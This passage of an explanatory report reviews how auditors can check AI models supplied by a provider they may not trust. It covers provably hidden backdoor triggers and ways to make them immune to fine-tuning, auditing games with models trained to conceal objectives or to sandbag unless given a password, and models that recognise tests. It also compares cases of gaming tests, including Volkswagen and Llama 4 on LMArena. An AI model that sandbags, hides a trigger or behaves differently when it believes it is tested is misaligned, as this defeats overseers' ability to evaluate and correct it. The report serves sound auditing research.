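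| How the trigger hides | Models covered | Access that fails to reveal it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any model with long enough inputs | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Altered random numbers, cosine units | One hidden layer, trained by Random Fourier Features | White-box | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Altered random numbers, ReLU units | One random hidden layer | White-box | The planted clique problem is hard |
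| Altered compressing layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | White-box, except for a small advantage | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to stop others finding similar inputs |
| Obfuscation | Any obfuscated network; language models with a suitable steganographic function | White-box | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

None of these white-box proofs covers a language model whose weights come straight from ordinary training. For such models, black-box tests cannot rule out a planted trigger, and inspecting the weights may or may not reveal one. Experiments with deliberately altered models have shown that white-box access can help against less sophisticated triggers. But an auditor who searches the weights and finds nothing cannot certify that no trigger exists, because no known method finds them all.

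### Removing a trigger without finding it

The bank may not need to know whether a trigger exists if it can make the trigger harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that sums wrap round like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be right about 99% of the time, even if the program always gives a wrong answer when asked for x + y directly.

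The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. If an applicant's true risk is close to a weighted sum of income, debts and other details, the bank can work out the applicant's score from the model's scores for other, randomly chosen applications whose details combine to match the applicant's. Each one looks like an ordinary application, so it is unlikely to contain the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proved that such methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, their methods can produce an entire clean model. The bank needs only black-box access and does not have to assume the provider is honest.

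Cleaning does require knowing what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. The researchers also proved that no method can clean models for every possible population, and that for tasks without exploitable structure, cleaning takes no less work than training a new model. No formula of this kind is known for the right reply to a customer's question, so the bank cannot yet clean its chat assistant this way.

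A simpler defence, smoothing, averages the model's answers over copies of the same application with slight noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that this neutralises triggers that rely on changes much smaller than the noise. A provider that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs larger changes. The 2024 paper explains that the provider can also corrupt the answers to every application close to a chosen one without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

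Fine-tuning may not remove the trigger either. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts weights according to their effect on the training examples. Those examples contain no valid signatures, so in most natural versions of the signature trigger, the signature check stays unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also proved that a provider can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight slightly affects at most one copy and never changes the result, so gradient descent makes no adjustments. A bank would probably notice if its fine-tuning had no effect at all, but would be less likely to notice one small component that never changed.

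The bank could also leave the trigger in place and try to detect inputs that activate it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses this as a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When both sides have limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning the function, but it is impossible for classes of function broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

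### Controlling how the provider trains the model

An auditor can also try to prevent the provider from planting a trigger. Verified training records could show that the provider ran the agreed code on the agreed data, but the Random Fourier Features result means the auditor must control the randomness too. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to do this. The auditor could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest.

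Proving that a training run was correct takes considerably more computation than the run itself. Such a proof also suits a customer who specifies the training method and rents only the computing power. The bank is instead buying the provider's expertise, so the provider chooses the code and data. A proof that the provider followed its own instructions does not show that the instructions were harmless.

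Such controls would still restrict the provider's options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied triggers that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, for instance when someone pairs messages in a certain style with a harmful response. If a provider can train a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, an auditor with equally many such examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises it about as well. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the provider cannot install it this way either.

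Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position in a list of 16 was in the upper half of its range. The altered models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than chance. For three published types of trigger, based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, the average accuracies of the models and the reconstructions differed by at most two percentage points.

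The theorem does not apply if the provider edits the weights directly, tampers with the randomness or designs the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that even someone with the weights could not elicit the hidden behaviour. An auditor who could verify the code and the randomness would rule out the first two methods, leaving the provider only the training data to manipulate.

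The auditor would still need examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a single secret string, or two appearing together, Piccolo's examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight strings the defender needed more examples, and with ten most attempts failed. The search also started from a known harmful response, whereas the bank's auditor would not know which one to look for. An auditor with access to the training data would have the examples that planted the trigger, but would have to pick them out from all the others.

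## Experiments: what auditors find with and without inside access

The proofs about hidden triggers concern flaws hidden as well as is mathematically possible. To test auditors on flaws that are hidden less well, researchers run auditing games. They train a flaw into a model, give the model to people or programs that do not know what the flaw is, and count how often these auditors find it.

Later experiments followed the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in how its training scored it (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed could only send the model questions, whereas a team with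 the weights and the training data succeeded. Asking the model outright did not work under realistic conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that a person can interpret, did better.

The game suggests that inside access matters, but only one team lacked it. The successful team had both weights and training data, so the result does not show whether one or both helped it succeed. Training data alone can be useful. When Lamerton and Roger built models with a secret loyalty, a fixed set of black-box tests detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the model favoured, but a check of the training data found planted examples.

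### Comparing the auditor's tools

Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods. Covering every combination took 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

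The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it named ten possible behaviours and won if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, and most runs added one further tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
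| Many forced openings for the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Averaged across the five white-box tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but fell by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

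One of the 14 behaviours was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although two black-box tools raised it to 15.

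This does not mean that the weights hold less information than the answers, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text but had no helper to write the texts, the agent never tried to do so. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help of this kind.

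The most successful tools also require the auditor to remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's answer, which a provider's public service may not allow. On the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and average success was 22.2%. A provider with something to hide would presumably train its model this way.

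### Small models and unlimited questions

Black-box access has come closest to matching white-box access on small prediction models, which resemble the bank's loan classifier more than its chat assistant. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on data from simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an unusual relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk of death that starts to rise once a lab value passes a certain point. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public language models, with a tool for running calculations.

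Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, and reported none in the 21 runs on networks that did not. In 18 of these 60 runs it could only query the network, and its descriptions were as accurate as when it had the weights. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out some deaths among older women farmers, so that it underestimated their risk. Astra identified the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. When they took away the calculation tool and put the weights in the prompt instead, Astra became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

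In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang then trained eight models on data from real patients in a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk of one group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk with no medical reason. Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only queries.

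Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. But Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed the test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to matter, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. When there was a planted flaw, Astra nearly always listed it first. This helps an auditor who already knows that the model is flawed, but an auditor can't use the ranking to tell whether a model is flawed, because the lists for clean models also have a top item.

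The researchers wrote a short program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which three kinds to look for, but Astra's instructions named the same three. The study therefore does not show how well the program or Astra would find a flaw that nobody had described beforehand.

These results support the practitioners who consider black-box audits sufficient, on two conditions. First, the auditor must be able to send unlimited queries to a model with few inputs (25 in the stroke study). Second, the answers must be the model's real outputs, as they always were with Liu and Yang's tool. A bank can meet the first condition for a loan classifier but not for a chat assistant, and the second depends on the provider.

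Weights are of limited use to an auditor that cannot run them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and did not let it run any code. One model had learned to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra identified the altered model in 10 of 10 runs when the researchers had mixed the harmful examples throughout training, but in 7 of 10 when they had added them at the end. The second result could easily be luck, since guessing between two models succeeds half the time.

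In a harder version, Astra had to choose between two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In 23 of 32 cases, it identified the one that made the model lie or run a scam. When the harmful adapter took effect only after a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than chance, and it never found a trigger or described what one did. A real auditor would also not have a clean version for comparison.

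### A game with honest models in it

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the agent faced no penalty for a wrong accusation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, included honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd behaviors and padded the third with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

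A blue team of similar size received the weights of all five models and had to say which were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, but it could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct solutions. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model:

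| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much weaker model, including the probabilities that model gave to each word, so Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Oak's password was the indentation in the description of its tools. It performed well with two spaces and badly with the usual four.

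Access to a model's activations helps auditors only as far as they can interpret them. The blue team had the weights throughout, yet in the first phase it relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Probes would have given somewhat better results, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them.

Fine-tuning was more useful. Training on a single correct solution to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. This showed that Cedar was sandbagging and largely cleared Maple of suspicion, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on Yew or on Oak's hacking challenges. Training also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove sandbagging, whether or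 not anyone has detected it. An outside auditor could use it only if the provider allowed fine-tuning.

The game included only ten models, counting those in a practice round, and one blue team, so it cannot be used to estimate general error rates. It does show that skilled people with access to the weights and weeks to work can accuse the honest models and approve a dishonest one.

Auditors have done better against models that don't try to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage, and did not flag either of two harmless models. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, held hundreds of probing conversations at once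 and uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

### When the provider swaps the answers

In all these games, the auditor received the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues studied a provider that falsifies them. Their experiments used 1,500 small classifiers that each take five numbers as input. When the auditor asks about an applicant x, the provider runs the model on a different applicant and reports the result as the answer for x. It picks the most similar applicant who gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

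The auditor in this study is a small neural network. The researchers train it on about 1,050 of the classifiers to distinguish honest from swapped responses, then test it on about 240 others. They measure its success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

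When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, its score stayed at about 0.50 however many questions it asked and however large its network was. A bare "yes" doesn't show which applicant produced it. Seeing the model's raw numerical score as well raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average. Access to the last of the model's three hidden layers, nearest the output, added a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. The gain from the first layer makes sense because it still holds details about the applicant that later layers discard. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is still too low to accuse a provider based on a single answer.

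The provider in the experiment is also easier to catch than it could be, because it hands over real activations from the wrong applicant. A more determined provider could fabricate activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than flipping an answer. An auditor with its own copy of the weights would not need such a detector, as long as the copy matched the deployed model.

The same researchers found that inside access mattered much less when the provider was honest. On another 1,650 classifiers, access to hidden layers reduced the average error in estimating the fairness gap between two groups by only 0.01 to 0.03. Asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough to use them. The gap depends only on the model's answers, so genuine answers are enough to estimate it.

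A third experiment tested whether detectors could recognise lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the detectors scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing. These scores were for lies of the kind the detectors had trained on. With full access and the maximum amount of data, the average fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, more access lowered the score.

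Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, and that rules for audits should specify all three. A provider reluctant to open its model might offer the auditor more queries instead. Their results suggest that the auditor should accept the offer only if it trusts the answers, because extra yes-or-no answers never exposed a swap, however many there were.

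### Detecting an altered checkpoint

An auditor that holds the weights can also check whether someone has tampered with them. People often remove the refusals from published models and release "uncensored" versions that comply with harmful requests. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes a test for such versions. The test requires the weights of the suspect checkpoint and a trusted reference copy of the model it came from.

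The test combines two measurements. One compares how strongly each model separates harmful from harmless requests internally. The auditor runs both kinds of request through the reference copy and finds the direction in its activations that distinguishes them. It then measures the gap between the two kinds along that direction in both models:

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference)

An intact model scores close to 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the refusals disappear. The other measurement subtracts one set of weights from the other and asks how much of the difference lies along a single direction:

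E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The σ values, listed from largest to smallest, measure the size of the difference along each of its independent directions. Stripping refusals usually makes a narrow change, which gives a high E. Some harmless edits are narrow too, so E alone can flag them wrongly, and ρ alone misses edits that remove refusals along several directions. The test therefore puts both measurements on a common scale and adds them, counting a low ρ and a high E as signs of tampering.

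On 57 checkpoints whose refusals had been removed and 37 with harmless changes, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.84 for ρ and 0.90 for E alone. It missed 4 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. When Hurtado tested it on a model family that had not been used to set the threshold, it detected 90% of the altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. These rates suit a first screening. If 10 out of 1,000 checkpoints on a sharing site had lost their refusals, the test would flag about 9 of them along with about 109 harmless ones. The harmless set included no models trained to refuse more, which E might wrongly flag as tampering.

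If the provider supplies a doctored reference, the test's comparison can look normal, so Hurtado recommends a reference whose digital fingerprint the publisher has signed. An owner can also pass the test by training a model specifically for it, as Hurtado showed with one small model. The bank could apply the test only to weights it holds. For a service that somebody else hosts, it would need to compare the answers statistically instead.

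### Models that recognise a test

Even if the provider is honest, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Developers usually measure this by having a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this method to 15 models under four conditions. For 11 of them, the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition. Two versions of Qwen 3.5 peaked at about 5.5%, and Kimi K2.6 and Inkling also exceeded 5% in at least one condition. These tests examined how models respond to cues about preferences. A safety test that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave may be much easier to recognise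 as a test.

Such figures also count only what a model writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model whose training suppresses any mention of tests in its reasoning, although it can still infer from cues in the prompt that it is being tested. An auditor with white-box access can also use probes, which can distinguish test-like from ordinary prompts by the model's activations. An auditor with black-box access cannot use probes and can read the model's written reasoning only if the provider shares it.

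*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on how open-weight models answered benchmark questions. But Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. The effect may well depend on the test, because a model that suspects it is being tested has more reason to change how it behaves on a safety test than how it answers arithmetic questions.

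The same review cites a finding that models trained on documents describing how evaluations work scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. A provider could train a model on such documents on purpose, or by accident if its training data included published descriptions of the tests.

### From planted flaws to real providers

Except for Goyal and colleagues' test with swapped answers, these experiments gave the auditor the model it was supposed to examine. They measure how well auditors search a model, but provide little evidence about whether a provider would let them search the right one. The success of black-box tools in AuditBench is therefore weak support for relying on them when the auditor does not trust the provider.

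Real flaws may also be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a single behaviour into a finished model changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a flaw that emerges over a whole training run may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models to deceive, as a malicious developer might, which may hide sandbagging better than if it had arisen by accident. But sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

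The rules of the games also restricted the deceivers. Taylor and colleagues did not let the red team train its models against white-box detectors, although earlier work had shown that such training can defeat the detectors. A real provider that knew an auditor's methods could train against them. The auditors, meanwhile, knew to look for deception. Goworek and colleagues told Astra that one of the two models was poisoned, and the blue team knew that some of its five models might be sandbagging. An auditor of the bank's assistant has no such warning. Nor can these experiments be used to estimate how likely a model is to be dishonest, because the experimenters chose how many would be.

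## Documented cases: when the thing tested was not the thing used

The best-documented case of what companies do when they control the product being tested involves diesel cars.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests. In these laboratory tests, a driver follows a published sequence of speeds while the car's driven wheels turn on rollers. Examiners measure the exhaust emissions, much as a black-box auditor reads a model's answers. Volkswagen's software monitored speed, air pressure, engine running time and steering wheel position. A car that follows the published speeds for many minutes without turning is almost certainly on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit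 for nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the discrepancy by accident. It wanted to show European regulators how clean diesels could be under strict American rules, so it paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars on the road with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens had passed in a laboratory, but one emitted up to 35 times the limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment was probably not faulty.

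The engineers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015. The road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a repair, but California regulators tested the repair and found it inadequate. Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators refused to approve its diesels for the following year without an explanation. Computer scientists later extracted the software from the cars and found the code that compared a journey with the official test cycles, which they could have done years earlier if anyone had had a reason to look.

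The Volkswagen case leaves less doubt about intent than most. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The charges included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions but declined to say which ones. In 2016 the European Commission required on-road emissions tests to approve new types of car, although it initially let them emit about twice the laboratory limit on the road.

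A road test works because the manufacturer no longer has the car, and the car's software can't easily distinguish a researcher from a commuter. The bank's chat assistant stays on the provider's servers, so the closest an auditor can get to a road test is to send questions through an ordinary customer's account, and the provider may still recognise the auditor.

### Meta and the regulators' searches

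Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators used it to judge how well Meta was dealing with fraudulent ads, such as fake celebrity endorsements of investment schemes. Like a black-box auditor, they could see only what Meta's system returned, though they were not conducting a formal audit or testing an AI model.

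A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), used internal documents to describe Meta's reaction. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none in the last four days of the campaign. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing.

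Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and that losing advertisers could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Japan did not impose the requirement, though Reuters did not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so that ads it had blocked no longer appeared in the results.

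Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads, because the company removed them from its platforms as well as from the library. If so, the regulators' search results were accurate, since the ads they could not find were no longer running. But those results were a poor guide to the ads the regulators did not search for.

This case therefore differs from the falsified answers that Godinot and colleagues analyse mathematically, although it is their opening example. Canaries would have caught nothing. Regulators would have done better to keep their search terms secret, or to draw a random sample of the ads that people in Japan saw.

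A Reuters reporter tested Meta's defences by posing as a scammer and placing ads that offered a 10% weekly return. The ads ran for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, according to the reporter's account, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The reporter bought the ads through agencies whose accounts had special protection from automatic removal, so the result does not show how Meta treats ordinary advertisers. But the test did not depend on the Ad Library, and Meta could not prepare for it.

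The evidence of intent is strong but incomplete. In the documents, Meta's teams wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Responding to an earlier article in the series, Stone said the documents gave a selective view. No court or regulator has ruled on the searches. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam ads, which Meta rejected. *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the finding concerns how Meta assessed the risk and detected fake accounts, not what it did to the Ad Library.

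### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

The closest case involving a language model comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models. It shows visitors two anonymous responses to the same question and asks which is better. According to its leaderboard policy, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). It turns these votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

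On April 5, 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had published. People who tried the public model found it noticeably worse than the one on the leaderboard.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the experimental version's score. That version's responses were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that small differences in score separate many of the models, so the fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. But a bank that had chosen Maverick because of its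 ranking would have received a different model from the one that earned that ranking.

Meta had disclosed the substitution, but only in half a sentence. Its spokesperson called the submission "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to a report from The Verge held by the AI Incident Database. The report adds that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid submitting such a version. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on early problems at the services running them.

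In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is the closest the case comes to an admission, but it is second-hand, because LeCun had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes. Meta clearly chose to submit a different model, but whether it meant to mislead anyone is still disputed.

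### Picking the best of many attempts

Meta had tried other versions besides the one that earned Maverick's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on LMArena, and 43 from Meta when the site's separate ranking for models that handle images was included. The paper used about 5,800 random comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their own identity. LMArena did not require providers to publish every score, and it did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the one on sale.

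A provider that tests many variants and keeps the best gains an advantage even if all of them are equally good. Each score is an estimate β̂ of a model's true strength, with some random error, and for two or more variants the expected value of the highest estimate exceeds that of any single one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Suppose each score has a 95% margin of error of ±20 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, even with no falsified votes or scores.

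Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, so the difference between their scores is only noise. This is correct, but a provider exploits noise when it keeps the best of many scores. LMArena's argument that the gain is small is stronger. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, which gradually corrects a lucky early score. By LMArena's estimate, a provider that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes arrive. A lead of 11 points means winning just under 52% of comparisons. LMArena also dismisses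 a simulation that showed a far larger advantage, because the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but it doesn't help when the variants differ and the provider releases one other than the one tested. LMArena said it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this still lets companies submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. He thought the public could have learned something useful from the withdrawn scores about how reliably a company builds good models.

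A provider can also use the site to learn what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data from the site and other data. Raising the share of site data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that the test has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain among human voters could be smaller.

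Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own model appeared less often than its rivals. LMArena depends on the reputation of its rankings. It denies favouring large companies and says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows. After the study, LMArena announced that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

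### Errors and changes without proven deceit

In other cases, researchers relied on a company's evidence and it turned out to be wrong, but nobody has shown that the company intended this. Through a partnership called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics data on how people shared and viewed web links. In September 2021 Facebook told them that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. The academics had believed that everyone was included, and some had already published results. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, had noticed the problem by comparing the data with a public Facebook report. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error.

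People with no visible political leanings probably share less political news than others, so leaving them out could make Facebook's users look more political than they were. The academics could not have found the error by analysing the data more carefully. They needed a second source to compare it with, and Facebook happened to have published one.

The other case involves a study of the 2020 US election. For three months from late September, academics working with Meta compared people who saw Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with people who saw posts in chronological order. They found no measurable difference in political polarisation. But in early November, during the study, Facebook introduced emergency measures that showed people less material from unreliable sources. In 2024, other researchers calculated from separate data that these measures had cut the share of such material in the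 feed by about a quarter.

So for much of the study, the "usual" feed was not the one people used before the election or would use once Facebook withdrew the measures. The finding may still hold for the ordinary algorithm, but the study did not test it. Godinot and colleagues say the change happened without notice. Facebook had publicly announced some emergency steps at the time, but not in enough detail for anyone to work out their effect on the experiment. It said the steps were meant to limit false claims about the election, a plausible motive unrelated to the study.

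### Whether anyone has deceived a safety auditor

As of early December 2026, no AI provider has been publicly shown to have deceived a formal safety auditor. Volkswagen deceived a regulator about cars, Meta's searches concerned advertising, and LMArena ranks models by popularity rather than safety.

The more likely a deception would have been to come out, the more the lack of a known case should reassure the bank. Suppose the bank believes there is a 20% chance that some provider has deceived a safety auditor. If such a deception would become public nine times out of ten, the lack of a known case should lower the bank's estimate to about 2%. If it would become public only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

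The lower figure may be closer to the truth for an auditor who can only ask questions. In the cases above, none of the original examiners discovered the problem with the access they were first given. Outsiders drove the cars on real roads, someone leaked Meta's documents, and users could compare Maverick with its leaderboard version because Meta had published the weights. A provider would be much harder to catch if it kept its weights private and its staff leaked nothing.

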